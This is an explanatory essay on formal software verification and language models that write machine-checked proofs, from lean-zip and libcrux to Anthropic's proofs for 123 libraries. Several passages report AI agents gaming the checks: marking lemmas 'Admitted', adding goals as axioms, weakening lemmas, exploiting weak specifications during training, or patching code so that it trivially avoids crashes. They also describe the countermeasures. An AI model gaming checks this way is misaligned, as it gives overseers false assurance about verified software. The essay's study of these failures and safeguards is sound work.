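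Two of the mistakes were in the specification. One was a wrong constant in a rounding step, which could make a compressed 0 expand to 832 instead of 0. The Rust code used the right constant. The third mistake was a false lemma that numbers between 0 and 4,095 fit into a single bit.

F\* should have rejected both a proof that correct code meets a wrong specification and the false lemma. According to Symbolic Software, it rejected neither because the build settings made it accept the relevant modules without checking them. The firm found no script that turned on the full check for the module containing the lemma, although Cryspen's documentation listed that module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change to the code had to pass verification again.

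If Symbolic Software is right, nobody had completed the proof in these cases. They are therefore good evidence that code can be wrongly labeled "verified", but not that proved code fails. A wrong label matters just as much to a user who relies on it. The firm did not report that any of the three had made the library compute a wrong result.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), from the same firm, raised the count to 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that stopped the messaging app Signal from decrypting some data. The other four were in specifications and proofs. The firm's later paper, *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026), criticised Hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F\*.

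In the spring of 2026, the blogger kirancodes tested lean-zip, a program for compressing and decompressing files. Ten AI agents had written it and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test. Kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, wouldn't know the code was verified and give up early, then had Claude attack what was left. Over about 19 hours, Claude ran the program more than 105 million times on altered and malformed files.

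Claude found two bugs. One was in the code that reads ZIP archive headers, and nobody had proved anything about that code. The header of a 156-byte file could give the size of its data as several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime system, which every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but it computes this sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and may then write far more data than fits. An attacker can sometimes use such an overflow to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug.

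Lean's proof checking has had bugs as well. Two releases in July 2026, Lean 4.32.1 and Lean 4.32.2, each fixed a mistake in the kernel that a malicious program could use to prove anything. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used another Lean bug to get a very short false proof accepted.

Claude found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but this may be only partly because of the proofs. Lean normally prevents programs from reading or writing outside their memory, even when nothing has been proved about them, and Claude credited Lean's type system in its report. Without a similar unverified Lean program for comparison, the test cannot show how much of the result was due to the proofs and how much to the language.

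## Can language models write the proofs?

In 1979, both sides of the debate thought fully automatic verification was out of reach for all but the simplest programs, but ten AI agents have since written lean-zip and its proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also complained that accepting a machine's verdict would be blind faith, though this complaint only matters if machines can find proofs.

Automated provers are much older than language models. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces many of them to resolution, a method John Alan Robinson published in 1965. Given enough time, resolution can prove any valid formula of first-order logic, but it may run forever on an invalid one. Other provers always give an answer, but only on restricted subjects such as simple arithmetic.

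Such provers usually leave the programmer to find the invariants. A language model can suggest them because its training data includes many programs and proofs. A suggestion may be wrong, so a checker has to test it.

### How a model works with a proof assistant

The model starts with the statement to prove and the definitions and lemmas it may use. It writes a proof, or proposes a lemma that would make the proof easier, and the proof assistant runs it. If a step fails, the proof assistant returns an error message and the goal still open at that point. The model keeps revising its attempt until the kernel accepts a complete proof or the budget runs out, and a proof with even one gap counts as a failure.

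*A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) introduces Rocq with a small example, the lemma n + 0 = n. Rocq defines addition by two rules, 0 + m = m and (k + 1) + m = (k + m) + 1. Which rule applies depends on the number on the left, so Rocq can simplify 0 + n immediately but cannot simplify n + 0 without more information about n. Suppose the model's first attempt at a proof does not account for this.

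| What the model tries | What Rocq returns |
|---|---|
| Calculate both sides and compare them | Error: n + 0 and n do not match. The goal is still n + 0 = n |
| Induction on n | Two goals: 0 + 0 = 0, and (k + 1) + 0 = k + 1, assuming k + 0 = k |
| Calculate, for the goal 0 + 0 = 0 | Accepted |
| Calculate, then replace k + 0 with k, for the other goal | Accepted, with no goals left |

The finished proof looks like this, with n' in place of k:

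```
Theorem add_0_r : forall n : nat, n + 0 = n.
Proof.
  induction n as [ | n' IHn'].
  - reflexivity.
  - simpl. rewrite IHn'. reflexivity.
Qed.
```

At the last line, the kernel checks the whole proof. The failed attempt does no harm, since it never becomes part of the result.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a system called Aria that runs this loop without human help. Aria uses Claude Code, a general programming agent, and allows up to 30 retries for each lemma. After a rejection, it gives the agent the line that failed, the error message and the open goal. It also stops any proof step that runs for more than 300 seconds, because some steps search forever.

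Aria also has to stop the agent from cheating. Rocq lets people mark a lemma as "Admitted" to prove later, and an agent can use the same command to skip a hard proof. It can also add the goal as an axiom or make the lemma easier. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, saw tricks like these most often from general coding agents. Aria blocks edits that add such shortcuts and checks that every original lemma is still present and unchanged.

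### Training with the checker as judge

People have written relatively few formal proofs about programs for language models to learn from. However, a proof checker can mark any number of new attempts without human labour. Developers use it for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

One common training method compares several attempts at the same theorem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the checker accepts two. If an accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the average score is 2/8 = 0.25. The accepted proofs are 0.75 above the average and the rejected ones 0.25 below it. Training then makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones and less likely to write proofs like the rejected ones.

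Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained open models in this way to write verified Dafny programs. Their score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications. The verifier correctly accepted programs that met these specifications but did not solve the intended problem. Tan removed the faulty tasks, gave the models the verifier's error messages and let them try again. On the cleaned-up tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

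Long proofs are a harder problem for this kind of training. All eight attempts are likely to fail, in which case they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

### Splitting a long proof into lemmas

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, therefore also rewarded their model for splitting a theorem into useful lemmas. A split has to pass two tests. Lean must accept a proof that the lemmas together imply the theorem, and a program that tries random values must find no counterexample to any of the lemmas. Without the second test, the model could derive the theorem from a lemma that was false. If the split passes, its score is

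S = 1 − D/d(G)

or 0 if that is negative. Here d(G) is the number of logical and program operations in the theorem G, and D is a smoothed version of the largest such number among the lemmas, never smaller than that number itself.

Li and colleagues give the example of a program that finds the one element of a list that appears only once, when every other element appears twice. The theorem that the program is correct has 18 operations. They split it into a lemma about the single element, with 7 operations, and a lemma about the other elements, with 8. The score for this split is therefore at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. The model can receive this score before either lemma has been proved, so it can learn from the score before it can finish a long proof.

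Goedel-Code-Prover has 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It was first trained on 281,000 examples of splitting theorems and 151,000 examples of proofs, all generated with larger models. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points on VERINA, a set of 189 introductory programming exercises in Lean. Splitting theorems helped much more. Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% of the exercises when it wrote each proof whole, and 54.4% when another model split the theorems first.

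Other systems divide the work among several agents. In Yao and colleagues' CoCo-Prover, one agent decides which open goals to work on and how much to spend on them. It can send a goal to a conventional automatic prover, an agent that writes proofs, an agent that proposes lemmas, or an agent that investigates failures. This last agent looks for counterexamples and, if a lemma turns out to be false, discards only the work that depended on it. A lemma that several proofs need has to be proved only once. Without the agent that proposes lemmas, CoCo-Prover solved 27 of 30 test problems instead of all 30, and its costs rose by 42%.

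*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for part of liblzma, a compression library. Several agents work at once, but each may edit only one proof file, and none may change a definition or the statement of a lemma. If an agent finds a goal impossible to prove, it has to explain why and propose one correction, which a person then reviews.

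### Lemmas from existing projects

Before 2026, models proved about half the lemmas in real projects at best. Bayazıt and colleagues tested five models on two Rocq projects: 187 theorems about a basic library for the programming language Haskell, and the 579 theorems of Verdi, one of the verified distributed systems described above. Each model had one attempt at each theorem and saw no error messages. The best results were 51.9% of the theorems proved on the Haskell library and 30.6% on Verdi. In an earlier study, GPT-3.5, an older model, had failed on 520 of the Verdi theorems.

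The models relied heavily on the surrounding material. When Bayazıt and colleagues withheld the earlier part of the file and the relevant definitions from other files, the best score on Verdi fell to 7.8%. Some of the longer Verdi proofs were identical to the published ones, so the models may have memorised them. Others were clearly new. OpenAI's o4-mini took four steps to prove a theorem whose original proof took 24 lines, because it used the logically equivalent theorem just before it in the file.

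Kan and colleagues set Aria a harder test in 2026. Iris is a Rocq library for reasoning about programs in which several threads share memory, and a single lemma can take an expert hours or days to prove. The team deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and left the statements. Aria, running Claude Opus 4.7 without access to the internet or to earlier versions of the files, proved every lemma. It proved 79% on the first attempt. No lemma took more than 28 retries, and the hardest took 4.7 hours.

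Aria did equally well on three smaller collections:

| Collection | Lemmas | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| Core of Iris | 4,257 | all |
| Safety of parts of Rust's standard library | 217 | all |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 | all |
| Lemmas not yet translated from Rocq's version of Iris to Lean | 72 | all |

Earlier systems had proved only about one in eight of the reglang lemmas. The Iris proofs were public, so memorisation could have helped, although Kan and colleagues report that, except on trivial lemmas, Aria's proofs differed from the published ones. The 72 Lean lemmas had no earlier Lean proofs, but similar Rocq proofs existed.

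The run on the core of Iris took about 380 hours of model time, and a person only had to start it. For lemmas like these, Aria is the "out-to-lunch" verifier that Ralph London doubted anyone could build.

However, experts had already chosen Iris's definitions and broken its theory into lemmas that a person could prove one after another. This preparation is a large part of any verification. The seL4 team, for example, had to find more than 150 invariants as well as prove them. Aria's test did not include this kind of work.

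Researchers have also tested language models on seL4's own proofs, which now include more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems that depend on each other in long chains. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for old proofs in which the goal changed in a similar way from step to step, and reuses fragments of them. At best, it beat earlier methods by 26 percentage points, a relative gain of 186%, which implies a rise from about 14% to about 40%. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and a small open model, both far weaker than the one in Aria, so these results are a poor guide to what current models could do with seL4.

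### Small programs and whole repositories

Most benchmarks for proofs about programs use short functions. CLEVER has 161 problems, adapted from a collection of programming exercises. To complete a problem in full, a system must turn an English description into a specification, write the program and prove it correct. In CLEVER's 2025 tests, no system did this for more than one problem.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three general coding agents on the CLEVER benchmark. The agents seemed to do only moderately well, but the reference specification was arguably wrong in 80 of the 161 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of these findings. On the 78 tasks with a sound specification and no other defect, an agent using GPT-5.4 wrote programs and proved them correct for 72 (92.3%), and one using Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 70. An earlier version of the work,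 *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, also found near-perfect results on the correct parts of VERINA.

Yao and colleagues published the latest scores in October 2026. The programs and specifications were fixed in advance, so the scores measure only the ability to find proofs. AlgoVeri contains classical algorithms, NTP4VC contains verification conditions from larger programs, and Vero contains tasks from whole code repositories. The table gives each system's best result across models.

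| Benchmark | Tasks | Goedel-Code-Prover | Best general coding agent | CoCo-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 | 54.0% | 94.4% | 100% |
| VERINA | 189 | 68.8% | 87.8% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 62.3% | 79.2% | 93.5% |
| NTP4VC | 300 | not tested | 85.3% | 95.0% |
| Vero | 43 | not tested | 7.0% | 60.5% |

Language models now have perfect scores on the proof-writing tasks in CLEVER and VERINA, and near-perfect scores on those in AlgoVeri and NTP4VC. The perfect scores are slightly puzzling, because Sosso and colleagues had judged four CLEVER tasks infeasible, and Li and colleagues' software had found counterexamples to 23 VERINA tasks. These results can all be correct only if the teams used different versions of some tasks or, for CLEVER, different programs.

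On NTP4VC, CoCo-Prover used the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash to prove 285 of the 300 verification conditions for about $116, or 41 cents per proved condition. This result is especially relevant to the 1979 argument because checking such conditions was once proposed as a job for teams of "grunt mathematicians".

Human experts also fail on small tasks. Jain, Barke and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Proof?*, watched eight specialists write verified programs, such as a binary search, in sessions of about 90 minutes. Those using F\* completed seven of eight tasks and those using Verus six of eight. The tasks differed from the benchmarks' and the experts complained about the unfamiliar set-up, so these results do not show that models are better. But a model that solves nearly every exercise of this sort is at least comparable to specialists working under time pressure.

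Repositories are harder because the proofs share definitions and lemmas across many files. General coding agents solved at most three of Vero's 43 tasks, while CoCo-Prover, which organised the work of the same models, solved 26. Keeping track of the dependencies therefore seems to matter as much as the model. Tan built a benchmark from the proofs for curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses, and reported weak preliminary results in May 2026. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought success with small algorithms would not carry over to large systems, and so far it has carried over only in part.

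### What people using these tools report

Benchmarks leave out much of the work of verification, such as choosing definitions and repairing a plan that has gone wrong. Galois' 2025 blog post *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an attempt to do all of this work with Claude Code. Its author, who works on formal methods, asked the agent to translate a research paper on concurrent programs into Lean. Halfway through the plan, the agent had written 2,535 lines, nearly half of them proofs.

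The author thought the project had probably taken longer than doing it by hand would have. Most mistakes were easy to fix, but a few were conceptual and caused no error in Lean. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into code comments and later relied on those comments. Much of the code was definitions, and Lean could not check whether they matched the paper's meaning.

By early 2026 the reports were more favourable. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, a researcher describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to verify one stage of CertiRocq, a compiler for functional programs. The researcher had tried the proof by hand some years earlier and given up. The agent wrote about 7,800 lines of Rocq in 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the researcher several months. The seL4 project produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, and at that rate 7,800 lines would have taken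 one person about nine months.

The agent had a good example to follow, because the researcher had already proved a related stage correct and told it to use the same technique. The researcher wrote no proof code, but chose the next goal and explained the reasoning in English when the agent got stuck. Sometimes the agent worked for hours unattended and finished whole lemmas. In another project, it turned a 45-page handwritten proof about a language for smart contracts into 4,400 lines of Rocq over a weekend, and found a small mistake in the original.

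The essay also mentions two larger projects. A Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 algorithms and data structures from a standard textbook in F\*, producing more than 100,000 lines in weeks. In less than a month, Ilya Sergey used AI assistants to write a 39,000-line Lean proof about the Move programming language's borrow checker, the part of the compiler that rejects programs that use references to data unsafely.

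Line counts exaggerate these achievements a little, because models tend to write longer proofs than experts do. One of Aria's first drafts dealt separately with a string of trivial cases that the human proof handled in a single command. A second agent later shortened the draft to about the length of the human proof. People are also more likely to write about projects that worked, and none of these reports gives a failure rate for similar attempts. But they describe finished proofs, on problems that nobody had designed as tests. Claude has since written proofs about 123 existing open-source libraries.

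### Are some proofs too long for any machine?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also had a theoretical reason to think automation was hopeless. In the early 1970s, Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer had shown that some short statements are extraordinarily hard to settle. Some of their examples came from WS1S, a simple logical language whose sentences can refer to whole numbers, finite sets of whole numbers, and the step from one number to the next. It can express, for example, that every non-empty finite set of numbers has a largest member.

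A procedure can decide whether any given sentence of WS1S is true, but Meyer proved that every such procedure must be extremely slow in the worst case. For sentences of length n, the time needed grows faster than 2ⁿ, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or any tower of powers with a fixed number of levels. Stockmeyer and Meyer calculated that a circuit able to decide every sentence of up to 610 symbols would need at least 10¹²⁵ logic gates, too many to fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton.

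It follows that some true sentences have only enormously long proofs. Suppose that every true sentence of length n had a proof of at most L symbols. A machine could then decide any sentence of that length by listing every string of up to L symbols and checking whether one of them proved the sentence or its negation. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are roughly 100ᴸ strings to check, which adds only one level to the tower of powers. If L stayed below a tower of fixed height, the time to decide a sentence would also stay below a tower of fixed height, which Meyer showed to be impossible. The argument applies to any proof system whose proofs a machine can check reasonably quickly. It applies even when a language model finds the proof, because the model still has to write it down.

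But these theorems are about the worst case. They show that some sentences of a given length are very hard to decide, and the ones Meyer and Stockmeyer constructed describe the behaviour of machines with huge amounts of memory. The theorems do not establish how common such sentences are, or whether anyone would need to prove one. Since the 1990s, people have used a program called MONA to decide sentences of WS1S, including some about programs that manipulate pointers. MONA would be useless if ordinary sentences were nearly as hard as the worst ones.

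Dijkstra and Maurer had already objected that nobody had shown that proofs about ordinary programs are impossibly long. There is now evidence that they usually are not. Goedel-Code-Prover's proofs averaged between 130 and 167 lines on its three benchmarks, and the longest was 680 lines. seL4 needed 23 lines of proof for each line of code, which is a lot but nowhere near a tower of powers.

These figures come only from programs that somebody managed to verify, so they could omit many programs with impossibly long proofs. CLEVER gives a fairer sample, because its exercises come from a collection made to test code writing, without regard to how hard the programs would be to verify. When Sosso and colleagues had the three agents prove programs correct against specifications the agents wrote themselves, at least one agent succeeded on 158 of the 161 tasks. Some of the specifications may have been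 too weak, but the proofs were short enough for a machine to find.

Two of the CLEVER tasks that Sosso and colleagues considered infeasible depended on unsolved mathematical problems. One involves the Collatz sequence, which starts from any positive whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. A program that does this until it reaches 1 takes only a few lines, but at the time of their paper nobody had proved that it always stops. Even a very short program can therefore have no known proof, although a payroll program rarely depends on an unsolved problem about whole numbers.

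## What did the proofs for 123 open-source libraries establish?

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. A proof needs a precise statement of what to prove, but the libraries that most programs depend on rarely have formal specifications, so Anthropic and a start-up called Theorem used tests that programmers had already written.

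Unlike seL4, these libraries had not been designed for verification, so Claude had to work with code that other people had already finished.

### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes open-source projects, which only have to supply a fuzz harness. A harness is a short program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library, typically by calling a few of the library's functions in a fixed order. The harness function that receives the bytes is called the entry point.

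A C program that reads past the end of an array may carry on with the wrong data. Projects therefore compile their fuzz tests with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which add checks that stop the program when it uses memory wrongly or does something that the C standard leaves undefined. Many mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed then cause crashes, so a program that never crashes under these checks is free of them.

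*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turns such a test into a theorem. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program. Software from Theorem then joins this program to a formal description of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. No one writes any part of the theorem by hand. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

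The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without an endless loop, a memory error or a failed assertion. This holds however the modelled operating system responds to the program's requests and wherever the program's data sits in memory.

The number of possible inputs below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. Some of the bugs Claude found appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. The 64 MB limit is a setting, and raising it requires generating and proving a new theorem.

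How much a proof establishes depends on what the test harness checks. If the harness only passes a file to a parser, the theorem could hold even if the parser returned wrong values for every file. But many harnesses also check results. For example, a harness for a compression library may compress the input, decompress it and stop with an error if the result differs from the original. The proof then establishes that decompression always restores the original, much like the theorem about lean-zip.

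### Why prove theorems about machine code?

The theorems are about machine code, not source code. Compilers sometimes mistranslate correct programs, as the tests with Csmith showed. A proof about the compiled program accounts for any such mistake, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. Keles (2026) also points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that programs in every language end up as the same kind of machine code. One model of the processor can therefore replace a separate model of each language.

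Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V, a processor instruction set that is much easier to model than x86, which most PCs and servers use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives the example of strcmp, a standard C function that compares two pieces of text. In musl, the small C library used in the project, the RISC-V version of strcmp has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. In glibc, a more elaborate C library, the version for a recent x86 processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and a proof has to cover every path those jumps allow.

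However, as Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc. Their copies contain different machine code from the programs in the proofs. A mistake in a library's source code would usually affect both versions, so the proofs are still good evidence about the source. But a compiler could introduce an error into the x86 version alone, so users of that version still have to trust the compiler.

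Zellic, the security firm that published Leip's post, is working on this problem with its partner V12. On 30 October they released a Lean proof covering complete runs of an x86 program that includes glibc. The proof assumes a particular processor model and does not rule out a crash while glibc is starting up, before the program's own code begins.

### What happened when Claude found a bug

If some input crashes a program, the theorem is false and no proof exists. When Claude found such a bug, it patched the library. The software then generated a new theorem about the patched program, and Claude tried to prove it.

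Patching gives a model an easy way to cheat, since a parser that rejected every file would never crash. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for auditing. These precautions matter to users because the theorem is about the patched library. The old version has no proof and may still contain a bug that the patch fixed.

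Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points, about two per library. The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Keles mentions a billion lines, but a typical proof has about 600,000, and 239 proofs of that length would total 143 million, much closer to OpenNET's figure.

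Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Unlike the proofs, a bug like the overflow is easy for an outsider to confirm by running the program on the input that crashes it. Keles similarly finds a bug report more convincing than an announcement that somebody has verified a system, because a person can review the report.

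OpenNET also describes two proofs that establish more than the absence of crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. Because a proof cannot show that this description matches the real CPython, the team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of them, and known edge cases caused all of the roughly 850 differences.

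### 391 lines of code and 630,000 lines of proof

cJSON is a library for reading and writing JSON, a common text format for data. Its parser, the part that reads JSON, has 391 lines of C. The proof about it has about 630,000 lines of Rocq, more than nine times as many as Maurer counted in *Principia Mathematica*.

The cJSON parser is only slightly longer than the package De Millo and colleagues imagined, but its proof is more than thirty times as long as the one they imagined.

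| Proof | Code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined in 1979 | 300 lines | 20,000 | 67 | The program meets its specification |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 | The C code does everything its specification requires |
| cJSON parser, 2026 | 391 lines of C | about 630,000 | about 1,600 | A test program never crashes on inputs below 64 MB |

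The comparison shows that a proof can now be very long and still be practical to produce. At the seL4 team's rate, writing 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. Experts would have written much shorter proofs, but it is hard to imagine anyone paying them to write them for 123 libraries. Longer proofs still cost more to generate because the language model has to write more text. Lim and colleagues list cheaper proof generation among the improvements the method needs.

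The ratios are a poor guide to how much each proof establishes. seL4's proof is less than a third as long as cJSON's but covers a much larger program and a much stronger property. The ratios also don't show that Claude needed seventy times as much proof as the seL4 team for the same work, because the 391 lines leave out much of the code Claude had to reason about. The compiled program includes parts of musl and the checks added by the sanitizers, and one line of C usually becomes several machine instructions.

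Counting lines of proof per instruction gives a more useful figure. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude's proofs are still very long by this measure. The ratio is numerically much closer to seL4's, but seL4's is per line of C, and an instruction does far less than a line of C.

### One test covers one way of using a library

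Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, think a fuzz test makes a poor specification. A fuzz test has to get random data into a library efficiently, so it usually calls a few functions in one fixed order. Other programs may call those functions in a different order, or call functions the test never uses.

To illustrate this, they wrote a small library that opens a block of data, reads it in pieces and closes it. The library should never copy more bytes than remain in the block, but it mistakenly compares each request with the size of the whole block. Their fuzz test opens a block, reads from it once and closes it. On the first read the whole block remains, so the mistake does no harm and the test doesn't crash on any input. Another program might read 40 bytes at a time from a block of 64.

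| Read | Starting position | Bytes remaining | Bytes requested | Bytes copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | 40 | 24 | 40 | 40 |

The second read goes 16 bytes past the end of the block. Reading in pieces is a normal way to use such a library, so code that people would call verified could still have a serious bug, even if the proof about the test is correct.

The example is artificial, but Lim and colleagues also examined 29 of the real libraries with published proofs and counted how many of each library's functions available to other programs appear in its fuzz harness. They then had AI agents write broader harnesses, which can call a library's functions in any order its documentation allows. The table includes five of the libraries.

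| Library | What it does | Functions in the fuzz harness | Functions in the broader harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON | 6.5% | 100% |
| libpcap | Captures network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| zstd | Compresses data | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| bzip2 | Compresses data | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | Compresses data | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

These figures probably make the proofs look narrower than they are. The count includes only functions that appear in the harness, but a single call to a parser can run many other functions inside the library. The fuzz tests also concentrate on functions that read data from outside, and an attacker can often choose that data but not which functions a program calls. Even so, a proof about the parser gives little assurance to someone who also uses cJSON to build or edit JSON.

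Nobody has yet proved the same kind of theorem for the broader harnesses. Lim and colleagues published these harnesses as challenges and expect them to be harder, because they can make any number of calls and each call can affect the next. With no fixed sequence to follow, a prover would need an invariant that is true after any permitted series of calls, like the loop invariant in the division program. For the small library above, the invariant is that the position never goes past the end of the block. The mistaken check breaks this invariant, so attempting the proof would reveal the bug.

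Lim and colleagues also used the broader harnesses for ordinary fuzzing and found new bugs. They do not report how many there were or how serious, but the finding supports their argument that the original tests had missed real problems. They left out the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which each offer more than 2,000 functions, because a harness for so many would be too large for people to review properly.

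### What the proofs assume

The model behind the theorems covers only single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file. Most programs load shared libraries when they start, and many use several threads. The proofs also do not cover hardware that behaves abnormally.

Keles argues that the trusted base is "still huge", because it includes the descriptions of both the processor and Linux. A mistake in either description could undermine all 239 proofs. But people need to check these descriptions only once, and further proofs can reuse them. Keles credits the announcement with stating its limits and what it takes on trust. He wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". For most of this project, that would mean saying that certain test programs never crash on inputs below 64 MB.

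Lim and colleagues found published proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries. Anyone can check those proofs by running Rocq, but for the other 91 libraries outsiders have to rely on the project's claim that the kernel accepted the proofs.

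## Can a proof be trusted if nobody has read it?

Rocq's kernel accepted about 630,000 lines of proof about the cJSON parser, and probably nobody will ever read them all. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that an unread verification was worthless and that a programmer could accept one only on blind faith. People who work with proof assistants reply that a machine can check the proof in place of a human reader, and that trusting this machine takes much less faith than trusting whoever wrote the proof.

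### Trusting a checker instead of an author

Suppose a formal proof in a toy logic is a numbered list of formulas, and the only rule is that B follows from A and "if A then B". A checker only has to confirm that each line either is a given assumption or follows by this rule from the two earlier lines it cites.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | given |
| 2 | if p then q | given |
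| 3 | if q then r | given |
| 4 | q | lines 1 and 2 |
| 5 | r | lines 4 and 3 |

To check line 5, a program looks up lines 4 and 3 and confirms that line 3 consists of "if", the formula on line 4, "then", and the formula on line 5. This only compares strings of symbols, so the check doesn't depend on what p, q and r mean or how anyone found the proof. A programmer could write this program in an afternoon, and the same program could check a list of ten million lines.

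The argument for trusting an unread proof starts with the rules, which are public. Anyone can see that each rule leads from true statements only to true statements. A correct checker accepts a proof only if every line follows the rules, so if the assumptions are true and such a checker accepts the proof, its last line, the theorem, is true. This holds no matter who wrote the proof, even if the author was careless, dishonest or a language model. People still have to examine the rules, the checker and the theorem, but none of these gets longer when the proof does.

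Real logics have more rules. John Harrison's proof assistant HOL Light has a kernel of about 400 lines, and the kernels of Lean and Rocq are many times longer. Anyone who distrusts a kernel can write another, provided the proof assistant stores its proofs in full. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete formal proofs that a small, separate program can check. The rest of the proof assistant can then be as complicated as its developers like. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in 1967.

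In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997), Robert Pollack imagined being told that somebody had a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, far too long to read. He split the problem of whether to believe it into two questions. The first is whether the file contains a derivation in the stated logic. A machine can settle this, and a sceptic can choose or write the checker. The second is whether the formula at the end means what people mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. To answer that, a person has to read the formula and the definitions it uses.

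Pollack admitted that this leaves a difference between the two kinds of proof. Someone who relies on a checker also relies on the physical fact that the computer ran properly. Pollack thought that someone who follows an informal proof doesn't need to rely on a physical fact in this way. Fetzer had made the same point about programs. But a person following an informal proof relies on memory and attention, which are physical too and fail more often than processors. A sceptic can also repeat a machine check on a different computer.

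### What people read instead

Asperti and colleagues agreed with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that people develop both proofs and programs socially, but argued that formal verification was compatible with this. They expected mathematics to become more like programming, with machines checking the proofs while people still discuss and share their work. The 1979 paper had quoted a logician's remark that intuition is the final authority. Asperti and colleagues answered that intuition helps people explain and absorb a statement, but it sometimes fails, so only a proof can settle whether the statement is true.

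They also pointed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a close connection between proofs and programs. Programming languages have types, such as "whole number" or "list of names". In a rich enough language, a theorem is also a type, and a proof of it is a program of that type. Checking the proof is then a kind of type checking, which compilers already do for huge amounts of code that nobody reads line by line.

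This comparison also weakens one of the 1979 paper's estimates. De Millo and colleagues wrote that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory and elementary analysis, would take about two thousand pages. Asperti and colleagues replied that a proof doesn't have to start from the axioms each time, because it can cite any theorem that has already passed the checker, as a program can call a function without copying its text. Two thousand pages would also be short by the standards of 2026.

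So people can concentrate on what many proofs share. Lean users have built a common library of mathematics called Mathlib, which had about 2.5 million lines in October 2026. Human experts review it, and they read its definitions and theorems because they need them for their own work. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis valued this kind of reuse in mathematics. The programs that check Lean proofs also get attention. *Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) counts 36 of them in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena. Mathematicians have time to study only a few theorems closely, but an hour spent examining a checker makes every theorem it has accepted more credible.

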